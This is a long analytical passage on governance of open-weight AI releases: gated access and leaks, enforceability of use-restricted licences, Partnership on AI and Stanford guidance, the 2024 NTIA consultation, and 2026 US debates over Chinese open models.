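One dishonest applicant is therefore enough to defeat a gate, and the risk grows with the number of people approved. If each recipient has a 1 in 500 chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 4 per cent with 20 recipients and about 86 per cent with 1,000. Careless recipients add to the risk, since an attacker can steal the file from a badly protected university server. Meta wanted LLaMA to stay with the researchers it approved, but it also wanted to reach researchers around the world, which meant approving many people and made a leak more likely.

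A gate may still be worthwhile for a few weeks of testing with a small group. It can also deter casual misuse and give the developer a way to warn users about a newly discovered flaw. Developers could try to make leaks traceable by giving each recipient a slightly different copy, which might discourage approved users from leaking the model if it worked. McDuff and colleagues mention work on "fingerprinting" models so that their owners can recognise them.

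### Enforcing the terms against an anonymous user

A licence has the opposite weakness. It covers every copy, but somebody has to enforce it. If someone runs BLOOM on a private computer and uses it to harass people, BigScience has to find out before it can act. McDuff and colleagues note that existing software can search public code for a licensed model but is poor at detecting how people use it. They suggest hidden marks in a model's output and public systems for reporting violations, but warn that universities and small teams may struggle to do any monitoring. Even when someone spots harmful text, it may carry no trace of the model that produced it or the person who requested it.

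BLOOM's licence reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses remotely and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Neither term does much to prevent misuse of a downloaded copy, because the licensor has no connection to that copy and people who have already ignored the rules on harassment are unlikely to keep the model updated.

If BigScience did identify the person, it would need a legal claim. Open-source licences rely mainly on copyright, because a programmer owns the code and can set conditions for copying it. Pistilli and colleagues point out that courts in Germany and the United States have enforced such licences. But Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that under American law, probably nobody owns the copyright in a model's weights. Copyright protects what a human author creates, but the weights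 are billions of numbers set by a program during training, and people choose only the data and the method. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning a question into an answer.

Courts do give copyright protection to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people rarely write it directly, so they might protect model weights too. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that a person wrote, whereas weights are not translated from anything a person wrote. This seems right, but it is a prediction about what judges will decide.

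Without copyright, a developer could still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who had agreed to the contract. A gate helps because each approved user has accepted the terms, whereas people who downloaded the leaked LLaMA had not accepted any. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. So even when a developer uses both a gate and a licence, as Meta did with Llama 2, the protection is strongest against the first recipient and weakens with each copy.

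It is also unclear who could sue. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and a third person misuses the improved version to harass someone. By default, the right to sue belongs to whoever owns the intellectual property. The paper concludes that this could be the original contributors or the later developer, depending on the details. The victim would have the most reason to sue but may have no right to, because the victim was never a party to the licence.

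### Known breaches and what followed

Stable Diffusion is the clearest test so far of such licence terms. Its licence bans harassment and exploitation, yet people have used modified copies to make fake sexual images of real people on a large scale. Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuit over this. As of December 2024, they knew of no AI developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms of use, though some companies had suspended accounts on hosted models. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that made such images with modified open models, but did so under California's business law, which applies regardless of a model's licence.

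In the best-known reported breach of Meta's terms, researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army adapted an early Llama model into a tool for intelligence work, according to a Reuters report in November 2024. Meta replied that this use was unauthorised and broke its policy. Days later it announced an exception to its ban on military use for American defence agencies and their contractors. Özcan and colleagues cite the Chinese case as an argument against relying on licences, but a foreign army is an extreme example, because no American court could realistically stop it whatever the licence said.

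Restrictions probably have more effect on companies with a reputation to protect and lawyers who read contracts. The RAIL Initiative argues that restrictions deter misuse even if nobody enforces them, because a licensor always could. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. The deterrent effect is also likely to fade if years pass without an enforcement case.

Many people reach open-weight models through a cloud service or a finished app, so some honest users may never see the licence terms. Yuskeselieva (2026), in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, argues that these intermediaries leave the legal duties in place but hide the licence in practice. BLOOM's licence requires hosting companies to pass its terms on to users, so it relies on each company in the chain to do so.

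Henderson and Lemley want legislators to ban harmful uses directly and are wary of relying on private contracts. California has relied partly on contracts anyway. Its AI Transparency Act requires some developers to make their licensees keep a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Someone who already has the weights could keep using them, so in practice the law depends on whether the state is willing to pursue the licensee.

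### The open-source objection

Many open-source advocates would reject use restrictions even if they were easy to enforce. The Open Source Initiative's long-standing definition of open-source software forbids licences that discriminate against groups of people or fields of activity. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the organisation objects that Meta markets Llama as open source even though its licence breaks both rules.

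It also gave a practical reason, which The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* summarises: nobody can know in advance which uses of a technology will turn out well. Linux became popular in medical devices, aircraft and rockets without its licence having to mention any of them. Meta's policy forbids uses involving critical infrastructure and controlled drugs, although a language model might help an engineer keep a power grid running or a doctor study addiction. BLOOM's ban on medical advice has the same problem. It was a sensible warning about a model from 2022, but it also applies to a much better model that someone later builds from BLOOM.

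Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, one of the drafters of the OpenRAIL licences, replies that developers who choose a plain open-source licence also send a message, roughly that they don't care what happens next. *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023) argues that worried developers previously had almost no alternative to keeping a model closed, so the restrictions allow some releases that would not otherwise happen. He describes enforcement as optional and sees the licence mainly as a way to establish norms. Most programmers know what the GPL requires without reading it, and he hopes AI developers will come to know the OpenRAIL restrictions in the same way.

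There is some evidence for this among developers. McDuff and colleagues found similar bans on harassment in the licences for BLOOM, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and most licences they compared shared some wording with at least one other. But this shows only that developers copied one another's rules. Muñoz Ferrandis wants a norm that users follow, and the history of Stable Diffusion gives little reason to expect one.

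The two sides disagree mainly about who should prevent harm. The Open Source Initiative's position is compatible with laws against harassment or fraud, which apply whatever tool a person uses. The licence's drafters wanted restrictions that could work before governments passed AI-specific laws, which few had done by 2022. As governments pass more of these laws, a licence's list of prohibitions adds less, except where a developer knows of a weakness in its own model that no law covers.

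### Licences in 2026

Several leading developers have since given up use restrictions. DeepSeek applied them to its V3 model but released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice and the licence text. Alibaba (Qwen), Microsoft (Phi) and the French company Mistral also released models under open-source licences. Stability AI dropped its restrictions for a time and then restored them. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes to uncertainty about clauses that no court has tested.

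The strongest open-weight models now come from China, and most of those released early in 2026 had permissive terms. Z.ai published GLM-5 under the MIT licence and Alibaba published Qwen3.5 under Apache 2.0. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence that requires very large commercial users to display the model's name but allows any lawful use.

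## Shared guidance: the Stanford review board proposal and the Partnership on AI

OpenAI, BigScience and Meta each set their own terms of release, but from 2021 several groups tried to write guidance that many developers could share. The most persistent was the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities, campaign groups and media organisations. In 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich proposed a review board in a post for Stanford University's centre for research on foundation models, which are large general models that others adapt to many tasks. All of this guidance was voluntary, and no developer appears to have publicly credited it with changing a release.

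### Publication norms in 2021

The dispute over GPT-2 was part of the background to the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), which followed two years of workshops and consultations. The white paper rejected some participants' view that researchers should concentrate on science and leave its effects to others. It made six recommendations to researchers, laboratory leaders, and conferences and journals.

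Under the guidance, researchers should state what is new in their work and what it is for, discuss how it might cause harm, and report how much computing it took. The computing figure helps others estimate what an attacker would need to copy the result. Jeremy Howard had to work this out himself for GPT-2. The discussion of harm should be in proportion to the advance. A paper on a small improvement in face recognition can cite an earlier one on surveillance, but a breakthrough needs its own analysis. Researchers should also regularly discuss these risks with colleagues, for example in seminars.

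Laboratory leaders should raise the subject of risks while a project is still an idea and easy to change. They should also praise people who point out risks, since a researcher may worry that doing so will put off funders or let a rival publish first.

The Partnership on AI recommended that conferences review papers in two separate ways. Ordinary reviewers would judge whether the authors had thought seriously about the consequences, and a panel from several fields would decide whether a paper was too dangerous to publish in full, which requires different expertise. The panel would also look for risks the authors had not described, because authors who feared rejection might hide the worst ones. It could ask for cuts, a staged release, or code shared only with vetted people. The Partnership wanted such measures to be rare because it thought wide publication was the responsible choice for most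 research.

This plan relied on researchers wanting conferences to accept their papers, so it gave conferences a lot of influence over academics but much less over a company that can put a model on its own website. The white paper acknowledged that AI research often bypasses peer review, and that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company is withholding something for safety or to protect a commercial secret. It suggested that the field consider an advisory body like the American board that advises on publishing dangerous biology research. That board's record was not very encouraging, since it once recommended cutting parts of some research, then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript.

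### The Stanford review board

By May 2022 the main developers handled access in very different ways. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience released models broadly, OpenAI let the public send requests to its servers, and Google and DeepMind published only papers about their largest models. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues argued that developers should not make these decisions alone. They reasoned that one developer's mistake could harm everyone, and that companies working separately would each have to discover the same dangers.

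Their board would have dealt only with access for researchers. A developer would announce which model was available and what research it most wanted. A researcher would submit a two- or three-page proposal covering the research question, the access and computing needed, and a plan for managing risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review the proposal and could question the researcher. The board's chairs would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it. The developer would make the final decision, but the public could see when it did not follow the board's recommendation.

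The board could match the type of access to the research. For some questions, the developer could run a test itself and send back the results. Other researchers would need to query the model themselves, and someone inventing a new fine-tuning method would need the weights, possibly on the developer's machines so that the developer could supervise their use. Researchers could also ask for code, training data or computing time to build their own model. Liang and colleagues expected norms to emerge from a series of these decisions, roughly as judges build up common law. Access would widen in stages from trusted colleagues to approved applicants to the public, but only after people had had time to study the model and it had met a safety standard that Liang and colleagues left for others to define.

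The Stanford proposal called for a board with members from universities, companies and civil society. The public would not trust a board dominated by developers, but excluding them might leave the board with little influence over what they did. Developers that took part would get advice and help from outside researchers and would share responsibility for their access rules. These incentives look weak, because a developer that published its weights had no access requests to manage, and a closed one could run its own academic programme, as Microsoft already did, without letting outsiders comment on its decisions.

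The board does not appear to have been set up. A year later, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, still listed a body to manage research access among the things that needed to be established. By then, Meta had run LLaMA's application scheme on its own. With a board, Meta might have had published criteria to show the senators who asked how it chose researchers. But the board would probably not have prevented the leak unless it had persuaded Meta to keep the weights on its own machines.

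### The Partnership's deployment guidance

On 24 October 2023, about a week before the first international summit on AI safety, the Partnership released a broader framework for companies that train foundation models. In its announcement, Partnership on AI (2023) named Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the organisations it had consulted. It invited public comments until January.

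To use *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a developer chooses a category of model and a type of release on the Partnership on AI's website, which then shows which of 22 guidelines apply. Each guideline has minimum practices and more ambitious ones. The model categories range from narrow tools, such as music generators, through an "advanced" middle group that includes GPT-4, Claude and Llama, to "frontier" models that go well beyond the state of the art. The types of release are open, hosted, internal and research-only.

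At a minimum, the developer of an open music generator should test it, document it, publish a list of its main ingredients (such as its size and the approach to its training data), and build in safety features that are hard to remove. A company that hosts a frontier model should follow all 22 guidelines. These include disclosing its testing plans before development starts, giving outside researchers enough access and time to test the model before launch, reporting safety incidents afterwards, and deciding in advance when it would retire the model.

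The Partnership meant the duties to grow with both capability and openness. But for open frontier models, where both are greatest, the guidance has only two short paragraphs instead of a list of duties. They advise developers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" and say that open release may become viable later if developers demonstrate adequate safeguards, without defining "adequate". A developer that openly released a frontier model despite this advice would therefore have less guidance than the developer of a music generator.

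The public comments led to more detailed advice on open models, but didn't fill this gap. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), one of three checklists from November 2024, covers open release of models in the middle category. The other two cover frontier models that a company hosts or uses internally.

The guidance's definition of a frontier model also fits current models poorly. It depends mainly on how a model compares with existing ones, so an open model a few months behind the best closed one could fall outside it, however capable. But a model also counts as frontier if its developer lets it act directly in the real world, for example by executing commands. Most leading models in 2026 can do this, so the guidance, read literally, would have nearly all of them start with restricted access.

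### The dispute over evidence

Seger and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, had already worked out in more detail what a developer could do instead of publishing a frontier model's weights. They worried that a future model might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, and that opening it would then help attackers more than defenders. They did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to open.

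With ordinary software, openness usually favours the defenders, because a patch tends to fix a bug completely and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Fixes for models are less reliable. Users may also not want them, because a safety update often removes an ability, so someone who uses an image generator to make nude art has a reason to keep the old version. Attackers also avoid most of the cost of building a model. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train but no more than 6 cents to answer a 750-word prompt.

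They proposed several ways to get some of the benefits of openness with less risk:

- **Staged testing.** A developer would host increasingly large versions of a model and study how people used each one. If it had to keep adding safety measures between stages, it should take this as a warning against publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could remove those measures.
- **Research access.** Vetted researchers would download the weights, or fine-tune the model on the developer's servers with more freedom than ordinary customers have.
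- **Rewards for finding faults.** The developer would pay members of the public who reported new safety problems. An early OpenAI trial attracted over 1,500 submissions but seems to have revealed little that its own testers had missed.

The warning sign in staged testing is useful because OpenAI never specified in 2019 what result would count against releasing the next version of GPT-2. Seger and colleagues also acknowledged that rivals may win customers while a developer waits, that approved researchers can leak the weights, and that a developer that picks its own testers may pick friendly ones. Openness also most helps people who build new applications, and making people fill out a form to get access works poorly for those whose ideas nobody has anticipated. Seger and colleagues doubted that developers would adopt enough of these measures voluntarily, so they wanted governments to enforce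 them when the stakes were high.

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues replied that the evidence for such warnings was thin. To show that open models add to a danger, they argued, a study should take six steps:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Show what open models add to the risk.
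5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. One of the six, by Seger and colleagues, discussed cyberattacks without giving evidence that open models made them worse. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study could still be right.

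The two papers partly address different questions. Kapoor and colleagues asked what the evidence showed about the models of early 2024, while Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with models that nobody had built yet, for which there could be no direct evidence. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when a mistake is reversible, but nobody can recall published weights. However, fear of future models could justify closing almost anything unless someone specifies what would count as a warning. The six steps don't resolve this problem and, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, leave out the benefits of release and any risk that nobody has thought of.

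Events have since supported Seger and colleagues on cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, partly because they knew of no successful attack that had used one this way. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Their judgement may have been correct in 2024, but by mid-2026 Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and leading open-weight models were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

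### Dividing the duties

Kapoor and colleagues also pointed out that no established norm divided responsibility for safety between the developer of an open model and the people who build on it. On 11 April 2024, the Partnership on AI and GitHub held a workshop on that question. The Partnership's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, published in July, divides 15 measures among four groups. The examples below come from the November checklist.

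| Group | Examples | Some of its duties | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers, which train and publish models | Meta (Llama 3), the Allen Institute for AI (OLMo) | Filter training data; fine-tune the model towards harmful behaviour as a test; consider staged release | They can't see how people use downloaded copies |
| Model adapters, which fine-tune them | The makers of Vicuna, a chatbot, and Meditron, a medical model | Preserve or strengthen the original safeguards; test the adapted model | Small teams may lack the resources |
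| Hosting services | Hugging Face, GitHub, Civitai | Act on complaints; hide or remove harmful models | Their rules affect people who upload models more than people who download them |
| Application developers | Midjourney, Meta's chatbot website | Filter outputs; watch for misuse; label AI-made content | They can't foresee every misuse |

The Partnership used the example of faked intimate images to show how the groups could work together. The provider screens explicit material out of the training data, and both provider and adapter add filters. The hosting service removes models tuned to make such images, the application developer adds detection and a way for users to report abuse, and social media companies limit the spread of any that still get through. This division makes sense because the hosting service can act even when the original developer can't. Kapoor and colleagues likewise thought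 it was too late to stop the spread of general image generators, but feasible to crack down on versions tuned for abuse.

Hosting services could check a model's documentation before publishing the model, but the Partnership saw problems with this. Many projects upload new versions constantly, and a service that approved each one might start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform. GitHub, which co-hosted the workshop, would have had to do some of this checking itself. The final text presents this check only as something hosting services "could" do, and much of the rest is just as optional, so a company would find the guidance hard to violate.

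Instructions and documentation mostly help people who would otherwise be careless. Someone who intends harm can ignore them and fine-tune the safeguards away. The Partnership recommended research into safeguards that would survive fine-tuning, but considered this research to be at an early stage, even though its 2023 guidance had made hard-to-remove safety features a minimum for narrow open models. It also pointed to measures outside the model to address deliberate misuse, such as better security in biology laboratories.

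The workshop left staged release to providers alone. They could widen the group of users step by step, or keep the weights private and publish other components, such as the training data and architecture, which researchers could examine for sources of bias. But Partnership on AI warned that weights could leak between stages, and acknowledged that nobody had yet set the risk thresholds at which a developer should hold back.

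### Who wrote the guidance and who used it

The Partnership says that more than 40 institutions helped with its 2023 guidance. Eight of the 15 working group members it names worked for Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. None came from Hugging Face, EleutherAI or a Chinese developer. The GitHub workshop included more open-source participants, including staff of Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the Allen Institute for AI, and the Partnership also thanked someone from EleutherAI. But the workshop's list of 23 experts includes nobody from Hugging Face, Meta or a Chinese company, even though the guidance gives hosting services such as Hugging Face several duties. The absence of Chinese developers matters more now that they make the strongest open-weight models.

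Several people worked on more than one of these texts. Aviv Ovadya, who studies AI and democracy, contributed to the 2021 white paper, co-wrote the paper by Seger and colleagues, and attended the 2024 workshop. Bommasani helped write both the Stanford proposal and the reply to Seger and colleagues, and also attended the workshop. This overlap probably helped the groups learn from one another, but it also makes agreement between the documents weaker evidence of consensus than it looks.

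The companies that took part made no commitments. The Partnership states that its guidance should not be read as the view of any contributor or organisation. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research, praised it as one of the most comprehensive frameworks for responsible release, but she was also vice-chair of the Partnership's board. Meta continued to publish Llama models. It had little reason to stop under the guidance, which placed Llama in the middle category and accepted open release for that category.

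Some of the guidance described what developers already did. The 2024 checklist recommends model cards, use-restricted licences and safety tools such as Meta's Llama Guard, all of which existed before the workshop. Similarly, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had in 2020 asked authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, and it announced a checklist on the subject about six weeks before the 2021 white paper. So when a developer's conduct matches the guidance, the guidance may have been based on that conduct.

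The Partnership planned to publish yearly case studies of developers applying its framework, which would have shown whether it made a difference. Its website still describes them as a future project, and the latest update there is from July 2024. The newest entry on the Partnership's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page, a November 2024 article titled *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, offers the framework as a model for European guidelines. The OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI includes the framework under *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, but this isn't evidence that any developer uses it.

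Some releases in 2026 resemble what the Partnership recommended. The 2024 checklist suggests outside testing and deliberately harmful fine-tuning, and Thinking Machines did both before it published Inkling. But a careful company could easily have thought of them on its own. Z.ai, which the Partnership does not name among its contributors, wrote a separate framework with Concordia AI.

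## The US consultation on open weights in 2024 and what became of it

While the Partnership on AI was drafting its guidance, the United States government sought public comment on open weights. President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 assigned the consultation to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA took comments for 30 days and received 332. In July 2024 it recommended that the government let developers keep publishing weights for now and learn to recognise models too dangerous to release. Biden's successor revoked the executive order less than six months later.

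### What NTIA asked

The order covered "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. It defined a dual-use model as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters, suited many purposes, and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. A model met this definition even if it refused dangerous requests.

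NTIA published its request in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 26 February 2024 as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. Replies were due by 27 March. The notice cited several works on release, including Solaiman's scale of openness and Muñoz Ferrandis on OpenRAIL licences. It also cited Seger and colleagues on the benefits of open models, although their paper mainly urged caution about future ones.

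NTIA asked whether a model becomes "widely available" once 10,000 people or organisations have it or once a million do. It asked how long open models take to match closed ones and what might change that interval. It also asked which kinds of access offered a better balance of benefit and risk, and invited ideas for voluntary and mandatory rules.

### Three submissions on staged release

Hugging Face cited GPT-2, LLaMA and Stable Diffusion as precedents for staged release. Only GPT-2 is a good example, since the weights of the other two leaked.

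Hugging Face made a better argument about gates, distinguishing how many people have a model from how varied those people are. It argued that an independent organisation could admit researchers with specific, well-justified projects, so that critics with no ties to the developer got access even if the public did not. BigScience already used an application form for access to its training data.

Hugging Face gave no figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but observed that comparable open models had followed all the recent prominent closed ones. It argued that if a new danger emerged after release, a hosting platform could add warnings, steer users to a safer version, gate access to the model or remove it. Hugging Face runs such a platform and had an interest in this answer, but it acknowledged that these measures work less well for models people share through BitTorrent.

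The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, opposed broad regulation "based on speculative risks". CDT (2024) drew much of its case for openness from ordinary software, citing a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software without open source, but it conceded that open models might not bring all the same benefits. It wanted the government to support work on norms and best practices, and warned that the First Amendment might limit the government's power to regulate publication. It also reported that people had downloaded Meta's Llama models over 100 million times by December 2023, which shows strong demand. With so many copies already downloaded, a later restriction on those models could achieve little.

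The most cautious of the three was *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)*, from the AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group asked for "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to a release's risk. It preferred this to wholesale restrictions and wanted policy to lean towards openness. The text was likely to be a compromise, because its 23 signatories included Dan Hendrycks and Jaan Tallinn, who have both warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Nathan Lambert, who works on open models.

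The group made several practical proposals:

- Developers would have to give testers the information they needed to evaluate a model.
- The government would run voluntary pilots of staged and gated access.
- Developers would report flaws to a shared database, like the one for software vulnerabilities, so that makers of similar models could check their own.

It admitted that pilots might be slow and that nobody had settled who would pay for them or who would be liable if something went wrong.

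The group also broke a threshold into four parts: the property of concern, how to measure it, the value that matters, and the action that follows. Biden's order, for example, used the amount of computation in training as a sign of advanced capability, set the value at 10^26 operations, and required developers of models above it to report to the government. The group thought computation alone was a poor measure. Stable Diffusion 2 took far less computation to train than many large language models, but the group did not think its risks should be overlooked.

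None of these three submissions asked the government to ban the publication of weights. Seger and colleagues had gone further the year before, arguing that governments should enforce precautions where the stakes were high.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA set out three options in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*: restrict open weights, monitor them and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. It chose to monitor and prepare. Its full report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), concluded that the evidence could not definitively show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. The Open Technology Institute, which campaigns for wide access to technology, welcomed the approach in *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024).

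The monitoring had three steps. First, the government would collect evidence, if necessary by compelling developers of open and closed models to undergo audits and disclose information. It would also conduct and fund research on the safety of high-risk models and their uses, and support outsiders studying what particular models could do and how to reduce the risks. Second, it would evaluate the evidence, which meant measuring the open-weight lag, developing benchmarks, and hiring lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. Third, it could act on what it found. The strictest measure was to keep a model from the public entirely, and a milder one was to allow only hosted access. Officials could also leave the model alone and control something else, such as the materials needed for a weapon.

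NTIA also suggested subsidies for open models and cited the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that supports AI researchers, as a promising example. The summary of its recommendations did not specify any funding amounts.

Restrictions would become an option when a model's marginal risks "substantially outweigh" its marginal benefits. NTIA did not define that threshold, but an appendix showed how an agency could do so for one danger, an individual using AI to build a weapon. The agency would assess how much training a person needed to make the weapon with AI's help and how hard the materials were to get, with a suggested response for each combination of answers.

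| Where the materials come from | Average adult | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal limits | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | No action |
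| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

"Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for certain classes of model. "Materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means controlling how customers retrain closed models on sensitive data. The bottom row lists only "models" as a response, presumably because the law already controls the materials.

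NTIA intended the grid as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists. NTIA still went further than OpenAI had in 2019 or the Partnership on AI had in its guidance, because the grid set out in advance how to respond to particular findings. An agency that adopted such a grid would find it harder to dismiss an alarming result.

NTIA acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence that justified restricting a model might arrive only after someone had built or even published it. Measuring the lag between closed and open models could help, since a dangerous ability that appears first in a closed model gives the government some warning before an open model matches it. But by July 2026 the lag for cyber abilities was shorter than the nine months NTIA took to get from Biden's order to its report, so a government that waited for another consultation of that length would probably act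 too late.

The definition of a dual-use model was also becoming outdated. NTIA noted that Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, although only the larger model met the definition.

### What survived the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. NTIA's report was only advisory, so it had created no rights or duties for developers of open models that the revocation could remove. But the revocation did remove the mandate for NTIA's work and the basis for a federal drive to hire AI specialists, which NTIA had wanted to continue.

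The new administration kept the decision not to restrict weights and was more enthusiastic about openness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, NTIA was to bring people together again under the plan, this time to get more small and medium-sized businesses using open models. NTIA, which had asked in 2024 whether releases were safe, was now to work on the assumption that they were desirable.

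Government testing also survived in another part of the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Hansen reported in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews* that NIST was looking for companies that could quickly host newly released open-weight models. This would let officials study a model soon after its release, though not before. In June 2026, the same month as an executive order on government review of new models, the House science committee advanced a bill to establish NIST's AI centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

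Mandatory audits have made less progress. One bill would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits, much as NTIA had considered. But none of the 11 AI bills that committees cleared over the summer had reached a full House vote by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Another bill would apply the collect-and-evaluate approach to foreign models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which passed a House subcommittee on 1 September, would require the Commerce Department to publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries". According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), these would cover censorship, data security, safeguards against misuse and help with weapons, and would compare the models with American open ones. The bill would also support the adoption of American open models. Treating foreign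 and American models differently is questionable if the concern is weapons, because a dangerous open model is equally dangerous wherever its developer is based.

### The House chairmen's report on Chinese models

By 2026 the main question in Washington was who should use Chinese weights. On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that had adopted these weights. The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen also asked whether American policy left companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

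The chairmen compared Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argued that models would be harder to remove, since a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The comparison is weaker on dependence, because a Chinese developer can change the terms for its next model or stop publishing, but it cannot switch off a copy that an American company already has.

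Their concerns about hacking are better supported. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted only five months earlier. The chairmen added that removing the Chinese model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They also pointed to break-ins at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is much stronger evidence of misuse than NTIA had in 2024, though it does not show that the attacker would have failed with a different model.

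The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists five of them:

- start an American open-weight initiative;
- set a standard for where models come from;
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product;
- evaluate Chinese models systematically;
- bar them from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

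The first and fourth resemble NTIA's support for open models and its plan to collect evidence. The last, a ban on use by contractors, is a type of restriction that NTIA had not emphasised. It would restrict the use of models without restricting their publication, which is realistic because Congress cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. NTIA had warned that the effect of restrictions on weights would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones. But the ban would protect only against hidden flaws and dependence, and would not stop attackers like the person who broke into the Korean banks. The chairmen's other proposals, on sharing information about threats and strengthening defences, are more relevant to such attacks.

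Industry had been lobbying against restrictions since the summer. Microsoft published a letter in July calling for a strong, open American ecosystem. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, noted that the letter did not mention China. CNAS (2026) argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and wanted government and industry to have better evidence. Dille (2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance had asked Congress to keep open-weight models available.

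### The consultation as a way to make norms

Anyone could comment, and NTIA (2024) put all the comments online, so outsiders could check what each organisation had asked for. The process was more open than the Partnership on AI's working groups, and much more open than the House investigation, which relied on classified briefings and closed-door roundtables.

In practice, a good answer took time and expertise. The notice began on the same page of the Federal Register as a permit for a marine geophysical survey. Few people who adapt models in their spare time would have seen it there, and those who did had 30 days to answer a long list of technical and legal questions. CDT's submission noted that GitHub had more than 100 million developers. Three signatories of the working group's letter (Solaiman, Bommasani and Zoë Brammer) were well qualified to answer, but NTIA already knew their views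 because it had cited their work in its request.

It is hard to tell how much the public comments changed the recommendation. NTIA wrote that it based its findings largely on public feedback, and the recommendation is consistent with all three submissions. NTIA also assessed open models by their marginal risk, as CDT did. But its request for comment had already described the benefits of openness at length, so officials may have favored openness before anyone replied.

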